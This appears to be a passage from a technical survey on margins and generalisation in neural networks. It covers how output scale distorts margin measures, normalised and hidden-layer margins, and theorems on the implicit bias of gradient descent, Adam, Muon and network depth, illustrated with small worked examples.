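The output margin γ depends only on the network's outputs, so rescalings that preserve the function leave it unchanged. In this respect γ is a better measure than d(W). But doubling the last layer's weights and any biases doubles every output, and so doubles every margin. The largest output is still the largest, so the predicted labels and the generalisation gap stay the same. Li and colleagues object to γ for this reason.

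### An example with three classes

Our example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and three outputs, for "cat", "dog" and "ship". The first layer is W₁ = diag(1, 1), and the rows of W₂ are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3). When the inputs are not negative, the hidden units copy them.

| Training example | Input | Outputs (cat, dog, ship) | Margin | Outputs with W₂ doubled | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
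| Cat | (3, 0) | 12, 0, 9 | 3 | 24, 0, 18 | 6 |
| Dog | (0, 1) | 0, 4, 3 | 1 | 0, 8, 6 | 2 |
| Ship | (1, 1) | 4, 4, 6 | 2 | 8, 8, 12 | 4 |

Doubling the outputs raises the mean margin γ from 2 to 4. Before the doubling, a held-out cat at (2, 1) gets the outputs 8, 4 and 9, so the network mistakes it for a ship. Afterwards the outputs are 16, 8 and 18, and the network makes the same mistake.

Suppose a second network also fits its training data and has a mean margin of 3. It ranks above the original first network, but below it once we double the first network's W₂. If a set of networks all classify every training example correctly, we can produce any ranking by γ by scaling their last layers.

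In a ReLU network without biases, the factor can come from any layer. Doubling one layer's weights doubles the outputs, and scaling several layers multiplies the outputs by the product of their factors. Making all the weights of a ten-layer network of this kind 10% larger multiplies its margins by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

### Why the outputs grow after the data are fitted

Training scales up the outputs without anyone doubling a layer by hand. The usual loss for several classes is the cross-entropy, which for an example of class k is

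log( 1 + sum over j ≠ k of e^(−(fₖ − fⱼ)) ).

With two classes, this is the logistic loss. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, every difference fₖ − fⱼ is positive, so scaling up the outputs keeps lowering the loss, as in a linear model.

| W₂ multiplied by | Mean margin | Mean training loss | Loss on the held-out cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.055 | 2.13 |
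| 10 | 20 | 0.000015 | 10.00 |

A simple model shows how this growth depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate. In the model, training changes only one factor c, which multiplies the network's outputs, and every example has one rival class and margin c. The loss is then close to e^(−c), and a step with learning rate η raises c by about ηe^(−c). If c starts at zero, it is about log(1 + ηt) after t steps. Training for ten times as many steps, or with a learning rate ten times larger, therefore adds about 2.3 to the margin without changing any predictions.

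Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, observed this kind of growth in real networks. They trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, a task on which networks often generalise only long after fitting the training data. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the gradients lined up closely with the direction that scales up the outputs. When an optimiser removed that part of each gradient, the networks generalised without the usual delay. Scaling the outputs during training can therefore take the place of more useful changes to the weights, even though it is harmless in a finished network.

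Growth in the output's scale can even stop training. Once the output for the correct class exceeds the others by enough, the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero, and that class no longer contributes to the gradient. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, this happened earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones, and test accuracy stopped improving at that point.

In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) removed this rounding error and measured where the margin settles. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 31, using Adam with weight decay. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a tiny constant ε. As long as the gradient is much larger than ε, the steps stay about the same size and the margin m keeps growing. But the gradient shrinks like e^(−m), so it reaches ε when m is about log(1/ε). After that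 the steps shrink too, and weight decay stops the margin from growing.

| ε | log(1/ε) | Measured margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 | 100.0% |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 | 99.6% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 99.0% |

The margin doubles, but accuracy differs by no more than it varies between runs. (Barron and colleagues' margin is smaller than the one used here by at most 3.4, because they compare the correct output with a smooth version of the maximum over the other classes.) Without weight decay, the margins rose past log(1/ε). StableMax replaces the exponentials in the loss with a function that grows only linearly. With StableMax, the margin reached 3,200 at ε = 10⁻⁸, and test accuracy was 97.3%.

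Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training. All the networks in the table also generalise almost perfectly, so we cannot tell from them how well γ predicts the gap when gaps differ. But ε is a numerical safeguard that few people would expect to affect generalisation, and here it changes γ by a factor of two.

Stopping every network at the same training loss limits the problem by removing much of the difference in scale between networks. If every example had one competing class and the same margin, a loss of 0.0044 would mean a margin of about 5.4 in every network. In practice, margins are distributed differently in each network, so networks can reach the same loss with different values of γ.

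### Dividing the margin by the size of the weights

The more thorough fix is the normalised margin, which divides the output margin by a measure of weight size. In a linear model, this is γ/‖w‖. In a deep network, the divisor must grow by the same factor as the outputs, whichever layer is scaled. Unlike the norm of all the weights together, a product of layer norms has this property, because scaling one layer scales one term of the product.

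The table applies four divisors to the three-class network. The first change doubles the outputs, and the other two leave them unchanged.

| Mean margin divided by | Original | W₂ doubled | W₁ × 10, W₂ ÷ 10 | First hidden unit: weights in × 3, out ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.141 | 0.325 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
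| Product of spectral norms | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.132 |
| Path norm | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.283 |

The norm of all weights appears to correct for the first change only because W₂ accounts for nearly all of that norm. Doubling W₁ instead gives the same outputs but raises the ratio to 0.53. Dividing the margin by either product removes the effect of output scale, but the result then changes when we rescale a single hidden unit, even though this does not affect the unnormalised margin. The path norm passes all three tests, although adding hidden units that cancel each other would still change it.

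A well-known normaliser comes from a 2017 generalisation bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. It multiplies the product of the layers' spectral norms by a correction that adds up each layer's distance from some reference weights, relative to that layer's spectral norm. The output scale cancels exactly if the reference weights are zero, but only approximately if they are the initial weights, because doubling a layer's weights does not double their distance from the initial weights.

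### Loss after normalising the weights

Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of normalisation in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, using the loss instead of the margin. To get networks that fit the same images equally well but generalise differently, they trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, first with some labels shuffled and then with the correct labels. At a training loss of about 0.006, all the networks had zero training error, but those that had started with more shuffled labels did worse on test images. Larger initial weights had a similar effect.

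The training and test losses of these networks showed no clear relationship. Liao and colleagues then divided each layer's weights by their Frobenius norm, which changes no predicted label, and computed the losses again. In an experiment with three-layer networks, the points now fell almost exactly on a line,

test loss = 0.836 × training loss + 0.377,

with an R² of 0.9998. R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains.

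The line is less mysterious once we look at the size of the outputs. In a network trained on MNIST, normalisation reduced the average largest output from 60.6 to 0.027. For outputs this small, the cross-entropy is very nearly

log K − (fₖ − f̄),

where K is the number of classes and f̄ is the average output. The normalised loss is therefore log 10, or about 2.303, minus a normalised margin that compares the correct class with the average output instead of the strongest rival. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the point where both losses equal 2.303. Its slope then says that the average normalised margin on test images was about 84% of the average on training images, for every network in the experiment.

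This regularity is real, but it concerns the loss, and Liao and colleagues read too much into it when they describe it as tight generalisation. When they trained a network on random labels, its normalised training and test losses were nearly equal, but its training error was zero and its test error was at chance level, a gap of about 90 percentage points.

The normalised training loss was more useful for comparing networks. It was close to 2.303 for the random-label network, which means its normalised margins were very small, and among the other networks a lower normalised loss generally went with a lower test error. However, the networks within each experiment shared one architecture and one set of training settings, and differed mainly in their starting weights. The initial scale also directly affects the final norm, as in Das and colleagues' experiments, so this setting favoured a measure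 that uses norms.

### Setting the normalised margin directly

In Liao and colleagues' networks, the different starting points changed other properties as well as the normalised margin. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, controlled the margin directly. They scaled all inputs to the same length and reset each layer to a fixed Frobenius norm after every training step. They used a squared loss with a target output of α for the correct class and 0 for the others. A network that reaches zero loss then has a margin of exactly α on every training example, and because the norms are fixed, α determines the normalised margin.

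Bartlett and colleagues had found smaller normalised margins in networks trained on random labels than in networks trained on true ones. Farhang and colleagues first reproduced this result with five-layer networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, leaving the weights unconstrained and using α = 1 for true labels and α = 10 for random labels. They then fixed the layer norms and raised α to 100 for the random labels. The random-label network still fitted every training example, but it now had larger normalised margins than the true-label network, even with Bartlett and colleagues' normaliser. Its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the true-label network. The 2017 bound can hold for both networks, but it ranks them in the wrong order.

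Farhang and colleagues also built pairs of networks with matching normalised margins. In one pair, both networks learned the same 500 MNIST images, but one also fit 1,000 images with random labels, at the same target margin. On the 500 shared images, the normalised margins of both networks were between about 0.630 and 0.633. Test accuracy was 81% for the network trained only on clean data and 35% for the other.

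A second design kept the data the same, since a network trained on wrong labels can be expected to do badly. Farhang and colleagues drew random weights until a network correctly classified five images of the digits 0 and 1. They then used gradient descent to train a second network to give the same outputs on those images. Each pair had the same layer norms and almost identical margins, but at some widths the average test accuracy over 1,000 pairs differed clearly between the two methods. The difference must come from which functions each method tends to find among those with the same normalised margin. Networks are normally trained on far more than five images, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

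The same paper contains the best evidence in favour of the normalised margin. In three experiments, Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images, varying the initial scale of the weights, the target margin, or, with the layer norms fixed, the normalised margin. Larger normalised margins went with higher test accuracy. When they plotted accuracy against the normalised margin, the curves from the three experiments nearly coincided, which suggests that the initial scale matters here mostly through its effect on the normalised margin. The margins covered several orders of magnitude, probably a much wider range than in a realistic comparison of networks.

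They explain both sets of results with a Gaussian process, the probability distribution over functions that random networks approach as they become very wide. Suppose we draw a function at random from those that fit the training labels with margin γ. Its output at a new input has mean γC₁ and variance σ^(2L)C₂, where σ sets the scale of each layer's weights, L is the number of layers, and C₁ and C₂ depend on neither γ nor σ. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is proportional to γ/σᴸ, which is a normalised margin. When this ratio is small, noise mostly determines the predictions on new inputs. A typical function therefore generalises better when its normalised margin is larger, but a particular function with the same margin can still generalise very badly.

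The model also predicts that averaging the outputs of four networks, which halves the standard deviation, will help as much as doubling the normalised margin. In a test on telling even digits from odd ones, averages of many small-margin networks reached the accuracy of single networks with large margins.

### Margins at the hidden layers

Another approach measures the margin inside the network. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, a year before Jiang's larger comparison of generalisation measures, asked how far the activations of a layer have to move before the prediction changes. The exact distance is intractable, so they approximated it by

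(fₖ − fⱼ) / ‖∇fₖ − ∇fⱼ‖,

where j is the strongest rival class and the gradients are with respect to that layer's activations. At the input layer, this approximates the input margin, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes.

Doubling the last layer doubles the top and bottom of this fraction, so the output scale cancels without any weight norm. Layer rescaling still changes the distance at hidden layers, because multiplying the weights into a layer by c multiplies both its activations and the distance by c. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided the distance by the square root of the activations' total variance over the training set, which grows by the same factor. Unit rescaling still changes this normalised distance. For the cat in the three-class network, the normalised distance at the hidden layer falls from 0.71 to 0.26 if we multiply the first hidden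 unit's incoming weight by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3.

They computed these distances at the input and three hidden layers, and summarised each layer's distribution by its quartiles and two values marking its upper and lower ends. They predicted the generalisation gap by linear regression on the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers per network. They fitted the coefficients on 90% of a pool of networks and tested them on the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times. One pool contained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks, and the other two contained 216 and 324 ResNets with 32 layers. The table gives R² on the networks left out of the fit.

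| Margins used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Best single layer, normalised | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output margin with Bartlett and colleagues' normaliser | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |

These predictions are strong, but this is an easier test than checking whether a large margin means a small gap. The regression was fitted to networks from the same pool whose gaps were already known, and it could give each of the 20 numbers a positive or negative coefficient. The convolutional pool also included networks trained with 20% of the labels corrupted, and others with weight decay strong enough to lower their training accuracy, which made the gaps vary more than usual.

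Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, repeated the test on 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. The networks form eight sets covering six datasets and three types of architecture, and every network fits at least 99% of its training data. Mouton followed Jiang and colleagues' recipe closely, fitting new coefficients for each set. When only hidden layers were used, R² on left-out networks was above 0.93 in three sets, 0.69 in a fourth, and between 0.24 and −0.85 in the other four. A negative R² means that guessing the average gap would have been more accurate.

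This failure is partly due to the regression overfitting. When Mouton added the input layer, one set had 20 numbers per network but only 21 networks to fit, and the average R² was about −2,200. With two numbers per hidden layer instead of five, and no input layer, the lowest R² in any set was 0.30. Test accuracy also varied little in the two sets that remained hardest to predict, by 7 points in one and 3 in the other.

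Mouton then dropped the regression, ranked the networks in each set by their mean hidden margin alone, and compared this ranking with the ranking by test accuracy. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Margins at the first hidden layer agreed best with test accuracy, with an average τ of 0.51 over the eight sets, compared with 0.35 for the last hidden layer and 0.24 for the input layer. But the best layer differed between sets. For one set of networks trained on CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs, τ was 0.80 at the first hidden layer and 0.11 at the last. For a set trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.58 at the first and 0.83 at the last.

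Mouton also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter. When that hyperparameter was weight decay, the margin at the first hidden layer ranked the pairs almost perfectly in three sets (τ of 0.93 or more) but was weak or useless in four others (0.29 or less). Whether the margin works therefore depends on the dataset and architecture as well as the hyperparameter that varies, and someone with a new set of networks would not know in advance whether it will work.

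## What gradient descent selects in networks that are not linear

Distance and margin are natural measures for a linear model because training finds the nearest solution in regression and the widest separation in classification. If training did the same in deep networks, the two measures would at least describe which of the many solutions it reaches. Theorists have proved a similar but weaker guarantee for classification with a family of simplified networks. However, the solution training reaches also depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the network's depth.

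### The normalised margin during training

The main positive result is for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases or skip connections have this property, and L is their number of layers. Let m(W) be the smallest output margin on the training set, and ‖W‖ the norm of all the weights together. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the normalised margin

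m(W) / ‖W‖^L,

which stays the same when all the weights grow by the same factor.

They proved that once the training loss is low enough that every training example must be classified correctly, a smoothed version of this quantity never falls. For the exponential loss, which adds up e^(−margin) over the n training examples, the smoothed version replaces m(W) with log(1/loss). The two differ by at most log n. With 50,000 examples, log n is about 10.8, so if the smallest margin is 20, the smoothed value can be anywhere between 9.2 and 20. The theorem therefore constrains the actual margin only loosely until the outputs are large. The difference disappears in the long run because both quantities are divided by ‖W‖^L and the weights grow without limit.

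Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), each small movement of the weights W partly lengthens W and partly turns it. The lengthening cannot lower the smoothed margin, and the turning raises the smoothed margin because it lowers the loss at a fixed length. The smoothed margin therefore keeps rising for as long as the direction of W keeps changing.

Reaching the limit in the theorem can take a very long time. Lyu and Li showed that the norm of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/L), so in a ten-layer network it rises by only about 7% between step one thousand and step one million, while the outputs roughly double. In an experiment on MNIST, a convolutional network trained with a fixed learning rate had a normalised margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes over the data. A second run, which raised the learning rate as the loss fell, reached about 0.0012, nearly seven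 times as much. Its loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than ordinary floating-point numbers can represent. Networks that stop training at the usual point are probably far from the limit, and how far depends on the learning rate and the training time.

The theorem covers the logistic loss and the cross-entropy as well as the exponential loss. For ReLU networks, it applies only to gradient flow. The version for gradient descent with finite steps needs a smoother activation, such as z². The theorem does not cover ResNet18, because it has skip connections. It does not cover networks with biases either, although the normalised margin also rose in Lyu and Li's experiments with biases.

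### What a KKT point is

A rising margin need not end up at its largest possible value. As in a linear model, maximising the normalised margin amounts to finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li proved that the direction of the weights approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, or KKT point, of this problem. At a KKT point,

W = λ₁∇m₁(W) + ··· + λₙ∇mₙ(W),

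where mᵢ is the margin of example i, ∇mᵢ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and no λᵢ is negative. Only examples with a margin of exactly 1 can have a positive λᵢ. In plain words, no tiny change to the weights can shorten them without pushing some margin below 1, as long as we ignore effects that are proportional to the square of the change.

In a linear model, every KKT point of the margin maximisation problem has the largest possible margin. In a network, a KKT point may not, because the KKT conditions ignore higher-order effects. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) compares this to finding a point where a function's slope is zero, which may not be a minimum.

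One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. The network is

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂,

and there is one training example, x = (1, 2), with label +1. Training starts at a = b = (1, 0). The gradient for a₂ is proportional to b₂, and the gradient for b₂ is proportional to a₂. Both weights are zero, so they stay at zero, and only a₁ and b₁ grow. Scaled to a margin of 1, the limit is a = b = (1, 0), with a squared norm of 2.

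This is a KKT point, but nearby weights achieve the same margin with a smaller norm. For example, a = b = (0.995, 0.071) keeps the margin at 1 and has a squared norm of 1.99. The smallest squared norm at this margin is 1, reached at a = b = (0, 0.707). The KKT conditions don't rule out the original point because they are first-order, and raising a₂ and b₂ from zero to δ adds only 2δ² to the output.

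### ReLU networks that miss the largest margin

Starting with weights at exactly zero is artificial, but Vardi and colleagues also give an example that works with random starting weights. It uses a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden units and no biases, trained on the examples (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both labelled +1.

Suppose the first hidden unit starts out active on both examples with a positive outgoing weight, while the second is inactive on both. An inactive unit outputs zero and receives no gradient, so the second unit never changes and the first must fit both examples alone. The first unit's incoming weights turn towards (0, 1), the direction halfway between the two examples. When the network is scaled to a margin of 1, these weights are (0, 2), the outgoing weight is 2, and the total squared norm is 8.

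If each unit handled one example instead, a squared norm of 3.88 would be enough, and the normalised margin, 1/‖W‖² in this network, would be 0.26 rather than 0.125. The limit isn't even a local maximum of the margin. We can tilt the first unit's incoming weights slightly, to (0.01, 1.96), and use the second unit to make up the small drop in the second example's margin. Both margins stay at 1, and the squared norm falls from 8 to 7.92.

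The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. If the second coordinate of both examples is 0.01 instead of 0.25, the limit has a squared norm of 200, while a solution with one unit per example would have a squared norm of only about 4. Small changes to the training examples do not remove the problem.

With normally distributed starting weights, however, the two units start in this arrangement only about 0.6% of the time. A wider network would also nearly always start with some units that respond to just one of the examples. The construction proves that no general theorem can guarantee the maximum margin, but we cannot infer from it how often trained networks fail to reach it.

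Vardi and colleagues looked for conditions that rule out such cases. Fully connected linear networks of any depth do reach the largest margin. For two-layer ReLU networks, the limit is a local maximum of the margin, but not necessarily the global one, if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example. Non-zero weights in every hidden unit are not enough. Even the local guarantee fails for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at several positions, and for some networks with three or more layers.

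Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, found a case where training does reach the global maximum of the margin. Their networks have two layers and use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a number between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. A linear model can separate the data, and for every training input x the dataset also contains −x with the opposite label. Gradient flow from small enough starting weights reaches the largest margin at any width, and the resulting classifier is linear. Earlier theorems that they review don't have these restrictions on the data, but apply only to networks with infinitely many hidden units, or a number that grows exponentially with the input dimension.

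The same paper shows that this is fragile, because adding three suitable points to any linearly separable dataset can lead gradient flow to a linear classifier whose margin is not the largest. The network with the largest margin is then non-linear. If the correct boundary is a straight line, the network with the smaller margin may well generalise better.

### The square loss and a single ReLU unit

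With the square loss, training can end at finite weights, which raises the question of whether it picks the solution closest to the initial weights, as in linear regression. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) asked more generally whether there is any function R of the weights such that gradient flow always ends at the solution with the smallest R.

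For a single unit whose activation function is strictly increasing, gradient descent selects, among the weights that fit the training data, those that minimise a function R, the distance from the starting point. For a single ReLU unit, max(0, w·x), that starts at w = 0, no such R describes which weights gradient descent selects. The proof uses three training examples.

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
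| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, g, g) | 0 |

The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for any s ≤ 0 and g ≥ 0, because the unit is inactive on the third example. The solution with the smallest norm has s = 0, but gradient flow reaches it only when g = 0. When g = 1, gradient flow ends at s ≈ −0.04, and when g = 5, it ends at s ≈ −0.21.

The difference arises early in training, when the first two examples push the second weight above zero and make the unit active on the third example. That example's target is 0, so training lowers the third weight. Later the second weight turns negative and the unit becomes inactive on the third example. The third weight then stops changing, so its final value depends on how strongly the third example affected training before the unit switched off.

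If gradient descent always selected a solution that minimised some function R, then R would have to take the same value at all these end points, because each minimises R over the same set of solutions. Rotating the inputs rotates the end points, and scaling the targets scales them. Vardi and Shamir used these two facts to prove that R must be constant over all non-zero weights, so minimising R does not favour any non-zero solution over another.

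The result is exact, but in this example, with s = −0.21, the norm is less than 0.1% above the smallest possible value. Vardi and Shamir also proved that the final weights of a single ReLU unit are at most twice as far from the initial weights as the nearest solution is. Under gradient flow, the distance to any given solution never increases, so the final weights are no farther from that nearest solution than the initial weights were. The triangle inequality then gives the factor of two.

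Adding an outgoing weight v gives the smallest two-layer network, v·max(0, w·x). Du and colleagues' conservation law implies that its two layers stay balanced if they start near zero. Vardi and Shamir argue that this balance is the only part of the network's implicit bias that a function of the weights can describe. Their proof relies on an assumption about where training ends, which they support with simulations. They suggest looking for approximate descriptions of the bias, or for functions that also depend on the training data.

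### A better fit with an ever larger norm

For one ReLU unit, the norm is still roughly right. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a problem where it goes completely wrong. The task is to complete a 2×2 matrix with three known entries:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | unknown | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The model is a linear network that represents the matrix as a product of two or more square weight matrices. It is trained to reduce the squared errors on the matrix's known entries. An earlier conjecture held that gradient descent, started from small weights, would find the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

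If x is the unknown entry, the nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms of an exact solution are all smallest at x = 0. Every exact solution has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. Under the paper's assumptions, gradient flow never changes the sign of the determinant, and a random start gives a positive determinant half of the time. In those runs, the determinant stays positive, so the product matrix can get closer to fitting the known entries but never fit them exactly.

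Suppose training has fitted the two entries of 1 exactly, and the entry that should be 0 is currently e. The determinant is then xe − 1, which for a small positive e is positive only if x is greater than 1/e.

| Current value of e | Training loss, e²/2 | x must be above | Frobenius norm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

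As the loss goes to zero, x goes to infinity, and so does every matrix norm, because no norm can stay bounded while one entry grows without limit. The weights must grow too, since the Frobenius norm of a product is at most the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. So d(W) also goes to infinity, although a perfect fit exists with a norm of 1.41.

As the norms grow, the matrix approaches rank 1, a simpler form in which one row is a multiple of the other. At x = 0, both singular values of the exact solution are 1. At x = 100, they are about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix is almost rank 1. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that low rank describes the solutions that gradient descent selects better than any norm does.

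The example also works when the known zero is slightly wrong. If that entry is 0.01, the weights can stay finite, but x must still end at 100 or more from half of the random starts. Razin and Cohen saw the predicted growth in simulations with ordinary gradient descent, and it was clearer with three or more layers than with two.

The theorem covers only linear networks trained by gradient flow on the square loss from balanced starting weights. Razin and Cohen chose the three entries so that low norm and low rank conflict. On other matrices the two can agree, and a preference for low rank may then look like a preference for low norm.

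### A different margin for each optimiser

So far, the margins in this section have been relative to the Euclidean norm, because gradient descent uses it implicitly. Of all small steps with a given Euclidean length, the one along the negative gradient lowers the loss most. Measuring the length with a different norm gives a different steepest-descent method. Limiting the largest change to any weight gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. Limiting the sum of the absolute changes gives coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the largest gradient.

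*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem to the whole family of steepest descent methods. Once the network has fitted the data, each method raises a smoothed margin normalised by its own norm, and the weights approach KKT points of the corresponding margin-maximisation problem. The proof compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the norm can grow. This comparison works only for the norm that defines the method's steps, so the proof does not guarantee that a margin in any other norm will rise.

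When a linear model is trained from zero on one example, x = (2, 1) with label +1, gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1), sign descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). The table lists the output margin of each solution, scaled to 1, divided by three different norms of its weights.

| Method | Weights | Divided by Euclidean norm | Divided by largest weight | Divided by sum of weights |
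|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.40, 0.20) | 2.24 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (0.33, 0.33) | 2.12 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Coordinate descent | (0.50, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each method has the largest normalised margin in its own norm, so the choice of norm determines how the methods rank, regardless of their test error. The same problem arises when comparing networks trained with several optimisers, because a network ranks higher under any single norm if its optimiser matches that norm.

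The most widely used optimisers are not exactly steepest-descent methods, because they average gradients over many steps. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proved that this averaging does not change the preference if the learning rate falls suitably. Gradient descent with momentum still favours a large margin relative to the Euclidean norm, and Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest single weight. Muon, a newer optimiser that makes all the singular values of each matrix update equal, favours a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer.

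These theorems are further from practice than Tsilivis and colleagues' result in one respect, because they require smooth activations, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks. They also assume that the direction of the weights converges, and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1) while its sum over time goes to infinity. A rate of 1/t qualifies for any network with more than one layer, but a constant rate doesn't.

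Adam's implicit bias depends on even the tiny constant ε in its update. An earlier theorem that keeps ε shows that Adam is biased towards a large Euclidean margin, like gradient descent, because the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε and Adam then divides them all by nearly the same number. Gronich and Vardi leave ε out because it is usually negligible during real training. But gradients can shrink to the size of ε in a long run, as they did in Barron and colleagues' small transformer, so the norm that describes Adam's bias can depend on how long training continues.

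### Low norm against low sharpness

Most of these theorems assume infinitely small or shrinking steps, but practical learning rates are often large enough to limit the sharpness of the solutions gradient descent can select. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. On a simple bowl-shaped loss sx²/2, where s is the sharpness, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore cannot settle at a solution with a sharpness above 20. In real networks, the sharpness often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value, a regime known as the edge of stability.

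*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) measured how this limit affects the norm. The basic experiment trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using all the images at every step. Within each comparison, the networks started from the same small weights and trained to the same loss, so only the learning rate differed.

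Below a critical learning rate, the final norm and sharpness hardly changed with the learning rate η. The critical rate was about 2 divided by the highest sharpness on gradient flow's path to the same loss. Above it, the sharpness fell roughly as 2/η, while the norm rose overall, sometimes after a brief dip. The sum of the absolute weights, the Euclidean norm and the nuclear norm all followed this pattern. The same trade-off appeared in convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and with other definitions of sharpness, including some that rescaling does not change.

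The networks with the smallest norms never had the best test performance. In some settings, test performance kept improving as the learning rate and the norm rose. In others, it peaked at an intermediate learning rate, most clearly on MNIST with the square loss. A larger norm can therefore accompany a smaller generalisation gap when networks differ mainly in learning rate.

Matveev and colleagues explain the pattern with the model f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, trained on a single example. Suppose the correct rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and the example is x = (1, 2), with y = 3. Any weights with w₁² + 2w₂² = 3 fit this example. The last column gives the expected squared error on new inputs whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

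| Solution | w₁² and w₂² | Squared norm | Sharpness | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 1.25 |
| Correct rule | 1 and 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Smallest sharpness | 3 and 0 | 3 | 12 | 5 |

When the weights start small, gradient descent with a very low learning rate ends close to the solution with the smallest norm. At a learning rate of 0.1, that solution is unstable, because only solutions with a sharpness of at most 20 are stable. Of these, the correct rule has the smallest norm. At a learning rate of 0.12, the limit falls to 16.7, and the stable solution with the smallest norm has an error of 0.87. As the learning rate increases, the error falls and then rises, while the norm only rises.

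Real training may not follow this calculation exactly. In the toy model, gradient descent can diverge even when a solution with low enough sharpness exists. The experiments used small networks and did not use random batches, which would also influence the solution. Low sharpness is also not a reliable substitute for low norm, because Matveev and colleagues cite several studies in which sharper solutions generalised better.

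### Depth, rank and class separation

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines how adding layers changes which solution training selects in classification. It uses a simplified classifier in which each example's feature vector is a free parameter. L weight matrices, with no ReLUs between them, then map these features to one output per class. The loss is cross-entropy, with no weight decay or other explicit penalty.

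With one weight matrix, training favours neural collapse, in which all the classes are equally far apart and the angles between them are as large as possible. Researchers often observe something similar in the last layers of real networks. Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse does not have the largest margin relative to the weights when there are at least three weight matrices and four classes, or two matrices and six classes. Solutions with lower rank can then have a larger relative margin, but neural collapse is still a local optimum, so training can end there.

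Low rank has an advantage because the model multiplies many matrices together. Scale each of the L weight matrices, and the matrix of features, to a Frobenius norm of 1. If each has r equal singular values, every singular value is 1/√r. Multiplying the L + 1 matrices gives outputs with a total norm of

r^(−L/2).

With ten classes, the neural collapse solution has rank 9. In a network with four weight matrices, a rank-2 solution produces outputs about 20 times larger than the rank-9 solution does with weights of the same size (an output norm of 1/4 rather than 1/81).

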